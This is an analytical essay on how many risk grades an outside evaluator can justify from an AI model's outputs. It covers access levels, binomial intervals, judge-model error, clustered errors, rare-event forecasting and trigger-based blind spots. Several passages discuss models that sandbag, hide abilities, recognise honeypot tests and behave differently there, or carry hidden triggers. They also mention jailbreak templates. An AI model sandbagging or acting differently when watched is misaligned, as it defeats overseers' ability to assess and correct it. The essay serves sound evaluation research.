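# How fine a risk grade an outside evaluator can justify from an AI model's outputs alone

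## What a risk grade claims and what outputs can show

A risk grade for an AI model is an ordered label, such as "low" or "B", that places the model between two boundaries on some measure of risk. The company that built a model can grade it using the weights, the training records and its own internal tests. Outside evaluators, such as researchers, rating firms and government institutes, can often only send prompts to the deployed model and read its responses. How many distinct grades those responses can support depends on the risk being graded.

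Take an evaluator who has bought an ordinary key to a commercial model's API, the interface through which customers' software sends text to the model and receives replies. The evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests. A judge model, that is, another AI model that labels replies, flags 38 replies as breaking a written standard, which gives a violation rate of 3.8%. Now the evaluator has to pick a scale. One has three levels: low below 5%, medium from 5% to 20%, high above that. The other has seven, with boundaries at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32%. On the three-level scale the model is "low"; on the seven-level scale it lands in the third grade, just under a boundary. (The figures are illustrative.)

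Both labels express the same kind of claim. If θ is the true value of the quantity and b₁, b₂ and so on are the boundaries, then grade k means that b₍k−1₎ ≤ θ < b₍k₎. An evaluator needs evidence for both the lower and the upper boundary, except at the ends of the scale. The bottom grade needs evidence only for its upper boundary, because a violation rate cannot fall below zero, and the top grade needs evidence only for its lower boundary. One in three grades on the three-level scale therefore needs evidence for both boundaries, compared with five in seven on the seven-level scale. A finer scale is harder to defend because its boundaries are closer together and a larger share of its grades need evidence for both.

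Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) argue in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* for rating a finished model from its behaviour, much as a home inspector rates a house without knowing how it was built. But they say that a measure should give the same value whoever takes it, as long as the system has not changed, and that two models with different values should differ in some way that matters for risk. Every extra boundary on a scale has to meet that second condition, so the evaluator with the seven-level scale would have to explain why 3.9% and 4.1% deserve different labels.

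### What a customer's key opens

Most evaluators now describe access in terms from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which adapted them from security and software testing. Black-box access lets an evaluator design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities from which the model samples its words. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including its weights, activations (the intermediate values inside the network) and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), and the ability to train it further. The paper adds two categories of its own. "De facto white-box" access lets an evaluator run any process on the model without being able to copy it, and outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the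 model, such as code, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses almost the same black-, grey- and white-box categories.

An evaluator who can only query a model can still use fixed test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks that worked on another model, and automated searches that don't need gradients. Casper and colleagues describe the limits of this access. There are far too many possible inputs to cover, so evaluators choose the prompts they think are relevant, and their choice biases the result. They also can't test the parts of a system separately. A commercial service may wrap its model in filters that inspect prompts and replies, and the evaluator sees only the combined effect. In the example above, an evaluator with a customer's key can't tell how many of the other 962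 requests were declined by the model and how many were stopped by a filter.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts as black-box several things that ordinary customers don't get: raw reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before its final reply), versions saved partway through training, the ability to turn off safety filters, and helpful-only models, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, puts reasoning traces under grey-box access. It lists them under "model internals" and lists helpful-only variants separately. The level of access required for fine-tuning, or further training on the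 evaluator's own data, has also changed. Casper and colleagues allow it only from de facto white-box access upward, while Charnock and colleagues allow it with grey-box access.

Two reports that both describe their access as "black-box" may rest on evidence of quite different strength, because a helpful-only model lets an evaluator see what refusals would otherwise hide, and a reasoning trace can help to tell a refusal or poor effort from a real limit of ability. *Output access* is a narrower term. It means that an evaluator can send inputs to a deployed model and read its final replies, but cannot see reasoning traces, internals or development records, and has no helpful-only version to compare. It matches the access that Charnock and colleagues place below black-box, where evaluators can test only the commercial release. Even AL1, the lowest of their three access levels, includes more than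 a customer's key provides. They warn that guardrails on the commercial release can obscure the upper limit of a model's abilities, and that rate limits can keep a test too small for firm statistics.

### Four objects of a grade

"Low risk" can refer to at least four quantities: the violation rate on a fixed prompt set, what the model is able to do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity), or the harm that people should expect from its use. Evaluators and their readers easily shift from one to another, but evidence about one does not automatically support a claim about the others.

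Outputs are direct evidence of the violation rate because the rate is a property of outputs. The evaluator can set upper and lower bounds on it, and the gap between them depends on the number of prompts and the quality of the judge. A judge that cannot distinguish between two requests that call for different replies will sometimes pass a bad answer or fail a good one, and the reported rate will change if a different judge scores the same replies.

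A model's violation rate on one prompt set may not hold on another. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that aggregate rates of this kind depend on the mix of situations in the benchmark. Suppose a model breaks the standard on 1% of plain requests and 20% of requests framed as role-play. A prompt set with nine plain requests for every role-play request gives a rate of 2.9%, while an even split gives 10.5%. The same model moves from "low" to "medium" on the three-level scale and up two grades on the seven-level one, and neither mix is the correct one. A violation-rate grade therefore applies to a model and a prompt set together, and it can be quite fine-grained as long as the prompt set is named with it.

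### Why a success counts for more than a failure

Capability is harder to judge from outputs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This definition separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it), and an evaluator sees only performance. If a model finds and exploits a software vulnerability, it can exploit that vulnerability, whatever happens in later tests. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the prompts and tools may not have brought the ability out, or the model may have refused or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Only a missing ability justifies a low capability grade, but the final reply often looks much the same in all four cases.

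*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of a model's measured capability rising sharply with no change to the model. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory error. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model new scaffolding, which is supporting software that structures how a model works through a task. GPT-4 Turbo then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. On almost any capability scale, that would move the model from the bottom grade to the top. GPT-4 Turbo is old by now, and Barnett and Thiergart suggest that newer models may depend less on scaffolding. Even so, an evaluator has no principled way to know that the last unsuccessful method was the best one available.

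Poor elicitation (too little effort to bring out the most a model can do) is a practical problem that more work might solve. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that part of the gap between what a model shows and what it can do would remain after any amount of work on the model. A small example illustrates the logic of the proof. An evaluator shows a model two pieces of code, one with a security flaw and one without, and asks whether each contains a flaw. A model that cannot tell the two apart has to give the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong. A model that can tell them apart may answer both correctly, but it may also answer "no" twice, just as a model that cannot tell them apart might. Two right answers, once repetition has ruled out luck, therefore prove that the model can distinguish the two, but a wrong answer proves that it cannot only if the evaluator assumes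 that the model is cooperating.

More generally, a model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws can reproduce the weaker model's behaviour exactly. When it does, an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot tell the two apart, however hard the questions are. Mahran also shows that a naive detector, which treats failures as a sign of concealment, can flag a model that is genuinely weak and clear one that carefully conceals its ability.

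The theorem establishes that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a real model could find or compute it, and it does not cover models that carry memory from one prompt to the next. It also concerns only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient to complete it. For ordinary models with no reason to hide anything, poor elicitation is probably the larger worry. Still, the proof shows that a claim that a model lacks an ability, if based on behaviour alone, assumes that the model cooperated, and the evaluator should state that assumption.

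An upper bound on risk is easier to justify for human misuse, because it only has to cover what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle set such a bound if they were better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses, but doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. Evaluators would probably need an advantage that attackers lack, such as helpful-only models or fine-tuning. An evaluator who sees only outputs has no such advantage, since attackers can buy the same access. The evaluator may still have more skill and patience, which may be enough to bound the risk from amateurs but is much less convincing against a state that employs specialists. The grade therefore needs to specify the attacker, since "low risk from unskilled users" may be defensible where plain "low risk" is not.

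A model's outputs can establish a minimum level of capability. An evaluator who watches a model complete tasks at the third of seven levels can report "level 3 or above", and such minimums can be reported on a fine scale. Reading "3 or above" as "3" is a mistake, because a grade of 3 also claims that the model's capability is below level 4. The top grade is the only one that successes alone can fully justify, because it has no upper limit. Reassuring grades are at the low end of the scale and depend entirely on an upper limit, which a model's failures cannot establish.

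### Propensity and expected harm

A model that can write a fraudulent email may rarely do so unasked. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what the subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice for AI suggests taking propensities into account. Within a tested range of situations, outputs can set both upper and lower bounds on a propensity, though tendencies might seem vaguer than abilities and harder to grade.

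Romero-Alvarado and colleagues show how. With most capabilities more is better, but a tendency can hurt by excess or by lack, so they give each test item a band of propensity levels within which a model is likely to succeed. With θ as the model's propensity and b₍l₎ and b₍u₎ as the lower and upper edges of the band, the chance of success is

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₍l₎)) · σ(a(b₍u₎ − θ)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how steeply the chance falls away at the edges, and A scales the middle of the band to exactly 1. They then choose the θ that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. Their own example needs no formula. A model with a liking for red has to pick the pot with more money. Offered $100 in a red pot and $101 in a blue one, it takes the red and loses a dollar; offered $100 in red and $200 in blue, it takes the blue. Its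 taste for red is worth more than $1 and less than $100 to it. That is an interval claim, and outputs alone supply both ends.

They tested the method on six families of language models that they had pushed toward one extreme or the other of four traits, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer without the relevant knowledge. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. The bands run on a seven-step scale from −3 to +3, but this only partly supports the seven-level option. The steps grade the demands of the test items rather than the danger of the models, the questions were easy by design, with three options each, and a model has no obvious incentive to conceal a preference for red.

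Evaluators look for dangerous propensities with "honeypots", staged situations in which a model could do harm and apparently get away with it. Barnett and Thiergart observe that bad behaviour in a honeypot can reveal misalignment, but good behaviour is not robust evidence of alignment, because a sophisticated model may recognise the test and behave differently outside it. Outputs can therefore support either a high or a low risk grade for conduct in the situations tested. For conduct in general, and especially for behaviour that a model has reason to hide, they can support a high grade but not a low one, as with capability.

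The public probably takes "high risk" to mean high expected harm, but a model's outputs provide little evidence about expected harm. A crude formula for it is H = N × q × v × s, where N is the number of users, q is the share of them who make a harmful request, v is the chance that the reply gives them real help, and s is the average severity of what follows. Testing a model helps estimate only v, and only roughly, because a reply can break a content standard without helping anyone. The other factors can vary enormously. With everything else equal, a service with 100 million users carries 10,000 times the expected harm of one with 10,000 users, while the highest boundary on the seven-level scale is only 32 times the lowest.

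The evaluator also cannot treat v as a fixed trait of the model, because the same model can behave very differently from one application to the next. Tlaie and Farrell note that this complicates any absolute assessment of "inherent risk". Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for the general mistake of judging the risk of a whole system and organisation from only a part, such as one component tested in isolation. An evaluator who bases an expected-harm grade on output access alone makes this error whether the scale is coarse or fine. To avoid it, the evaluator would need usage figures and some account of who the users are, which are outside-the-box information.

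### Relative and absolute grades

Justifying a grade is somewhat easier when the evaluator compares models with one another instead of using fixed boundaries. An absolute grade places a model on a scale whose boundaries don't depend on other models, like the blood sugar limit of 140 mg/dL that Piorkowski and colleagues cite. A relative grade ranks the model above or below its peers on the same test.

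Relative grades need less evidence than absolute ones because errors common to both models don't change their order. Suppose the judge model misses a third of all violations. The true rate in the opening example is then 5.7% rather than 3.8%, which is too high for a "low" grade on the three-level scale. A competitor with a measured rate of 9% has a true rate of 13.5%. Both measured rates are too low, but they still rank the models correctly. Much the same is true of a prompt set that is too easy or too hard, as long as it is equally so for both models.

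That condition can fail. Work that Mahran cites found that judges score a model higher when its mistakes resemble their own, so a judge may overrate one model and not the other. A tie also supports a weaker conclusion than a ranking. Mahran starts from the premise that judges who compare what they perceive can show that two things differ but never that they are the same, so an evaluator who finds two models "equally safe" may only have used a test too coarse to distinguish them.

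A model's rank also depends on which other models it is compared with. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues contrast two kinds of methods. Some estimate item difficulty and model ability together from a pool of systems, so each score depends on the pool. Others fix the scale in advance through written rubrics. Even the safest of ten models may be too dangerous to deploy, or all ten may be harmless. A ranking can therefore be enough for a buyer choosing between two services, but not for a regulator who has to decide whether a model may stay on the market.

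Outputs may not even show which of two models is more capable. If one model scores below another on a test of dangerous skills, the evaluator knows only that it showed less skill on that test. Ranking the models' abilities by their scores assumes that the prompts drew out both models' skills equally well and that neither model held back.

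## How many grades a test of a given size can separate

An evaluator can use outputs to bound the violation rate from both above and below, so this rate offers the best chance of justifying a fine scale from outputs alone. The number of violations found affects how fine the scale can be more than the number of prompts sent. For example, a scale with boundaries at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3% has five grades, the same number as the public benchmark in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025).

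An evaluator picks 1,000 prompts at random from a large pool, sends each to the model once and counts five violations. The best estimate of the violation rate is 0.5%, which falls in the middle grade. The exact binomial interval gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced five violations. Its lower limit is the rate at which five or more violations would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Here the limits are 0.16% and 1.16%, so the interval overlaps three of the five grades. With 60 violations in 12,000 replies, the estimate is still 0.5%, but the limits are 0.38% and 0.64%, and the interval fits inside one grade.

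Many evaluators use a quicker formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends an interval that extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate p̂. For yes-or-no scores, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of questions. Five violations in 1,000 questions give an interval of 0.06% to 0.94%. The approximation behind the formula works well for large tests with scores in the middle of the range, but with only five violations it shifts the whole interval down and excludes the 1% to 3% grade, which the exact interval leaves open. An evaluator who uses the quick formula for rare violations will therefore sometimes award a grade that is too good.

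### When the test finds no violations

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is just under 3. The bottom grade requires only this upper limit, so on the example scale the evaluator needs about 3,000 replies with no violations to award "below 0.1%". With one violation, the evaluator needs about 4,700 replies, and with two, about 6,300.

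A model whose violation rate is low enough for the bottom grade can still fail to get it. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the boundary, it has only a 22% chance of producing no violations in 3,000 replies. With 12,000 replies, the upper limit is below 0.1% even with six violations, so the same model has about a 61% chance of getting the grade.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply the same arithmetic at a larger scale in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. They ran OpenAI models on roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. With that many replies, a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of them has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

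Engineers who certify safety-critical software face the same bound at much lower failure rates. Evidence from testing alone that a system fails at most once in a billion uses would require three billion uses without a failure, or about 95 years of testing at one use per second. Even a long clean record gives limited assurance about future replies. Suppose the evaluator starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean replies, the chance that the next n are all clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, and the chance that the next 10n are all clean is about one in eleven. More confidence than that requires knowledge from outside the test, such as how the developers built the system, which output access does not provide.

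### Spacing, queries and the number of grades

The gap between boundaries sets how many violations an evaluator needs. When violations are rare, the standard error of the count X is about √X, so the relative error of the rate is about 1/√X. On a logarithmic scale the 95% interval therefore runs about 1.96/√X to either side of the estimate. A grade whose upper boundary is r times its lower boundary has a width of ln r on that scale. The interval can fit inside only if

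X ≥ (3.92 / ln r)².

The table uses the exact interval, which requires slightly more violations than this approximation. The last column applies to a grade whose lower boundary is 0.1%.

| Upper boundary ÷ lower boundary | Grades per tenfold range | Fewest violations needed | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 1,050 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 15 | 8,300 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 35 | 24,350 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 99 | 80,400 |

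Since X is about n times p, the condition means that an evaluator who wants g grades in each tenfold range of rates needs n to be at least about 2.9g²/p. Doubling the number of grades takes four times as many replies, and keeping the same number of grades at rates ten times lower takes ten times as many. The safest models are therefore the hardest to tell apart. A scale that is practical for a model that breaks the standard on 5% of prompts may be impractical for one that breaks it on 0.05%, because it would take 100 times as many replies.

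These are best cases because they assume an estimate near the middle of its grade. A model with a true rate of 0.95% belongs in the grade below 1%, but the evaluator would need roughly 150,000 replies before the whole interval fell below 1%. Any finite test leaves a range of rates around each boundary where the evaluator can't tell which grade applies.

On the example scale, no count of violations in 1,000 replies supports only the grade from 0.3% to 1%, and only a count of 18 or 19 supports the grade from 1% to 3%. A test of this size can support "below 1%" with four or fewer violations and "above 3%" with 40 or more, but a count from 5 to 39 supports neither conclusion. With 12,000 replies, all five grades become possible. Any count from 49 to 98 supports the grade from 0.3% to 1%, although the grade from 0.1% to 0.3% still needs a count between 20 and 24. An evaluator who counts 30 violations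 gets an interval from 0.17% to 0.36% and should report both grades that it overlaps.

### Replies that are not independent

So far each reply has counted as a separate piece of evidence, but replies in a test set are rarely independent. An evaluator might build 12,000 prompts by applying 50 jailbreak templates (wordings designed to get past refusals) to 240 harmful requests. A template that works on a model for one request will probably work for many others, so violations cluster by template.

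Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. It starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of replies in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over pairs of different replies within a group, sᵢ is the score of one reply and s̄ is the average score. If the replies in a group have nothing in common, the extra terms roughly cancel. If they always agree, each group counts as one observation. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered error was 1.1 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a reading test, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, it was 3.05 times as large.

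If the standard error is three times as large, the test is only as precise as one with a ninth as many independent prompts. If the DROP ratio applied to the 12,000 jailbreak prompts, they would carry about as much information as 1,300 independent ones. The interval around 0.5% would run from roughly 0.2% to 1.1% and overlap three grades again. Writing more requests would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from having only 50 templates.

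Asking the same prompt several times creates a similar illusion. Let xᵢ be the chance that prompt i produces a violation. With n prompts and K replies to each, Miller's decomposition gives the variance of the estimated rate as

(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K) / n.

Extra replies shrink only the second term, which measures the randomness of the model's answers. The first term measures how much prompts differ, and only new prompts reduce its effect. Suppose five of 1,000 prompts always produce a violation and the rest never do. Asking each prompt 12 times gives 60 violations in 12,000 replies, as in the opening example, but the repeats add no information. The interval for the violation rate still rests on 1,000 prompts and runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. If every prompt instead had the same 0.5% chance of producing a violation, all 12,000 replies would count as separate observations. Most test sets lie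 between these extremes, and the evaluator can find out where by comparing the replies to each prompt.

Miller advises against making the model answer less randomly to reduce variance, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make results differ more from prompt to prompt. In one of his examples, it triples the smallest variance the evaluator can reach.

### When the judge model makes mistakes

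At this scale few evaluators can read every reply, so a judge model labels them. If s is the share of violations that the judge catches and f is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, the observed rate is

o = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

When violations are rare, f matters far more than s, because almost all the replies are safe. If a judge catches 90% of violations (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags 1% of safe replies (f = 0.01), a model with a true violation rate of 0.5% will have an expected observed rate of 1.445%. In 12,000 replies, the judge would flag about 173, of which only 54 would be real violations. The ordinary interval around the observed rate runs from about 1.2% to 1.7%, which lies entirely within the wrong grade. A larger test would make the evaluator more certain of that wrong grade. Even a model that never broke the standard would get about 120 flags.

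Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. It solves the equation for the true rate:

p = (o − f) / (s − f).

In the example this gives (0.01445 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.5%. But the evaluator has to estimate s and f from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people have labelled as well as the judge, and this adds uncertainty. If m₀ of the labelled replies are safe and m₁ are violations, the variance is

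Var(p̂) = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

With 1,000 safe replies and 100 violations in the calibration set, the 95% interval for the example runs from zero to about 1.2%, which overlaps four of the five grades. Nearly all of the width comes from uncertainty about f. If the evaluator knew s and f exactly, the interval would still run from 0.26% to 0.74%, compared with 0.38% to 0.64% for a perfect judge. The variance would be about 3.6 times the perfect judge's, so matching its precision would take about 43,000 replies instead of 12,000.

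Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which replies to label. They label a small pilot sample, estimate both error rates, and then use the remaining labels on whichever kind of reply will narrow the interval more. When violations are rare, that means labelling safe replies. Ordinary practice is still far less precise than a fine safety scale requires. In their illustration, with a judge that is right on 90% of one class and 70% of the other, about 200 labelled examples narrow the interval to ten percentage points, but the four boundaries of the example scale all lie within three percentage points.

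Having people check every flagged reply takes less work. In the example, they would read 173 replies and discard the 119 false alarms. Then f no longer matters, and the only remaining errors are the violations that the judge missed. The evaluator can estimate s separately, although finding enough missed violations among thousands of safe replies also takes work.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of prompting judge models by comparing their grades with expert grades on essays, two kinds of biology task and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Giving the judge a single written rubric worked best, cutting the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline judges. It did about as well as a small pilot group of non-expert people, at less than a thousandth of the cost. This supports using judge models for broad scores,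 but a low average error does not show that a judge is good enough for rare violations. Two judges with the same average error can have very different false-alarm rates, and the false-alarm rate determines whether a boundary at 0.1% is meaningful.

### Why ranks are less stable than broad grades

Ranking avoids fixed boundaries, but each model's place now depends on its neighbours. To separate two models with rates p₁ and p₂, an evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false difference and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one needs about

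n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

replies from each. Rates of 0.5% and 1.5% take about 1,550 replies per model. Rates of 0.05% and 0.15% have the same threefold gap and take about 15,700. Neighbours in a ranking are often much closer than that: telling 0.4% from 0.6% takes about 19,500.

In a worked example, Miller concludes that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions, but his aim there is to detect a difference of three percentage points. His advice to analyse the difference between two models prompt by prompt is more useful here. When both models answer the same prompts, this removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder for every model. In one of his examples, it cuts the variance by a third.

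Fifteen models with true rates spaced equally between 0.3% and 1% all belong in the same grade. If each model is tested on 12,000 independent replies, the standard error of the difference between neighbours is about 0.1 percentage points, twice the true gap of 0.05. Each neighbouring pair then has roughly a three in ten chance of coming out in the wrong order, so a published ranking would probably reverse four of the 14 pairs. Adding models to the same range makes this worse because the gaps shrink, but it doesn't change any model's distance from a fixed grade boundary. A model near a boundary can still change grade between two tests, but most models on a coarse scale are not near one.

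*evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, notes that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that when two models nearly tie, even a modest judge bias left after correction can put the wrong one ahead. It also cautions against using one set of calibration labels for both models unless the judge is equally accurate on each.

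Some rankings hold up well. Sheahan and Carroll took replies from 15 models to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked an OpenAI model to flag any misaligned behaviour. When they switched to a different OpenAI judge, only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order, and models moved by about half a place on average. The check did not vary the prompts or use a judge from another company, so it leaves out two likely sources of instability. It also used a very broad measure, which common failures can dominate. Sheahan and Carroll separately ranked five OpenAI models on each kind of misbehaviour, once on WildChat and once in real use. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An overall ranking can therefore be steady even when the rankings for particular risks, which a buyer may care about more, are not.

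### Forecasting behaviour too rare to count

Violations that are absent from a test may still occur in use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a type of prompt that makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, but occurs only once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. Several groups have tried to estimate the rates of such events before observing any.

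One way to estimate the chance of a rare event from fewer samples is to make the event more common, then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a given prompt at around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 replies would usually include no harmful ones. The method creates an unsafe version of the model by altering its activations, which requires access to the model's internals.

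In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model's reply passes a chosen severity limit, using only prompts and replies. They send a batch of random prompts, keep the fraction with the most severe replies, generate new prompts near those, and repeat. If each round keeps a tenth, and after three rounds 20 replies in 100 pass the limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. They report estimates from as few as 200 queries, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

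The method works because the behaviours Eshra and colleagues chose, overlong and repetitive replies, come in degrees, so each round can aim for a more extreme reply than the last. A flat refusal doesn't show an evaluator how close the model came to complying. The random prompts are also artificial, built by a mathematical rule from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities should not be read as rates in real use. The probabilities could support a comparison between models on one fixed set of artificial prompts, but most risk grades imply something broader.

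Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. For each prompt they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the behaviour. A prompt that doesn't elicit the behaviour on one attempt may still do so once in a thousand, so these probabilities show how close the model came even when the test finds no violations. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in a much larger set.

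They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability fell within a factor of ten of the truth. For the share of prompts that exceed a chosen probability, which is closer to a violation rate, the average error was a factor of six or seven. That is impressive for behaviour that never appeared in the test, but an error of that size spans one or two grades on the example scale, so forecasts of this kind suit grades at least a factor of ten wide.

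Most of these experiments computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, the chances it assigns to each next piece of text. An evaluator who sees only outputs has to estimate elicitation probabilities by repeating each prompt many times. Jones and colleagues tried that too, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts remained accurate, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when some prompt would succeed more than half the time. But this method took at least a million replies, and many evaluators who could collect that many could run a larger ordinary test instead.

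The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts in use, and that the line stays straight far beyond the data. Schwarzer and Niekum show what happens when these assumptions fail. They scored eleven language models on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply opens with an offensive word. For all eleven, the forecast was lower than the worst result in the larger set. If a rare kind of prompt behaves differently from the common ones and the small test contains none, the line describes only the common ones. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only 34% of their forecasts, perhaps because a single model wrote all their prompts about a given substance from the same instruction, while real users write in many ways. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its failures are easier to forecast, but an outside evaluator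 cannot do this.

Forecasts do better when the evaluator starts from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate of violations in those replies to predict the rate after release. Across 60 combinations of model and behaviour, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model uses web search as a pretend calculator. For GPT-5.4, simply using the previous model's rates as predictions did about as well overall, although the simulation was usually better for behaviours whose rates had changed noticeably.

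Outsiders do not have those conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to test how much that matters. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 3.6 on average. This rose only to 4.0 when the judge could not see the models' reasoning traces, which is close to the position of an evaluator who has only outputs. Errors were far larger for behaviours tied to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. OpenAI staff wrote both studies, and nobody outside the company can check the private data behind them. Each study also used the same judge to measure the predicted and observed rates, so an error that affected both rates equally would not show up as a bad forecast.

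Across all behaviours, 95% of the WildChat predictions fell within about a factor of eleven of the rate in real use. If an evaluator measures a rate of 0.5% on 12,000 WildChat prompts, the binomial interval for the model's rate on prompts of that kind is 0.38% to 0.64%. The range for its rate in current use would be much wider, from about 0.05% to 5.5%, which overlaps all five grades. This range would probably be narrower for ordinary chat alone, but testing more WildChat prompts would do little to shrink it, because most of the error comes from the difference between those prompts and what people ask now.

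## Behaviour under conditions the test never meets

Forecasts from WildChat are wrong mainly because people now ask for different things than they did in 2023 and 2024. The error can be far larger when a model behaves well on almost everything in the test but badly on something common in use. Srivastava (2026) calculates how large this error can be in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*.

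The model in this preprint behaves badly only on certain inputs, its triggers. On every other input its replies match those of a safe model. Triggers make up a larger share of the prompts in use, δ, than of the test prompts. L is the gap in average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, between triggers and other inputs. If loss simply counts violations, the unsafe model's violation rate in use is higher than the safe model's by δL. Srivastava gives two examples. A developer tests a language model on prompts with almost no abusive language, but some users then write mostly abusive prompts. A self-driving car passes tests that include hardly any snow, but its buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

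Suppose an evaluator draws m prompts at random from the test mix, which Srivastava calls passive testing. However the evaluator turns the replies into an estimate of the risk in use, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares two models, one safe and one with triggers. The chance that m random prompts include no trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. Without a trigger, the two models behave identically, so the evaluator has no basis for giving them different estimates. But their true rates differ by δL, so the same estimate for both must be off by at least δL/2 for one of them.

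With illustrative values of m = 1,000, ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.2 and L = 1, the test has a 90.5% chance of missing every trigger. If the safe model never breaks the standard, the two true rates are 0% and 20%, and the formula gives an expected error of at least 4.5 percentage points. The real minimum is about 9 points. Whatever the evaluator reports after a test without triggers, the errors for the two models add up to at least 20 points, so they average at least 10, and such a test occurs 90.5% of the time. Srivastava's proof gives half the real minimum because it counts only estimates on the wrong side of the midpoint.

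Even 4.5 points is wider than each of the four lowest grades on the earlier seven-level scale, whose boundaries double from 1% to 32%. The safe model belongs in the first grade and the unsafe one in the sixth, yet both will probably produce 1,000 clean replies. The usual rule for a test with no violations puts the violation rate below 0.3%, which is correct for both models on prompts like those in the test.

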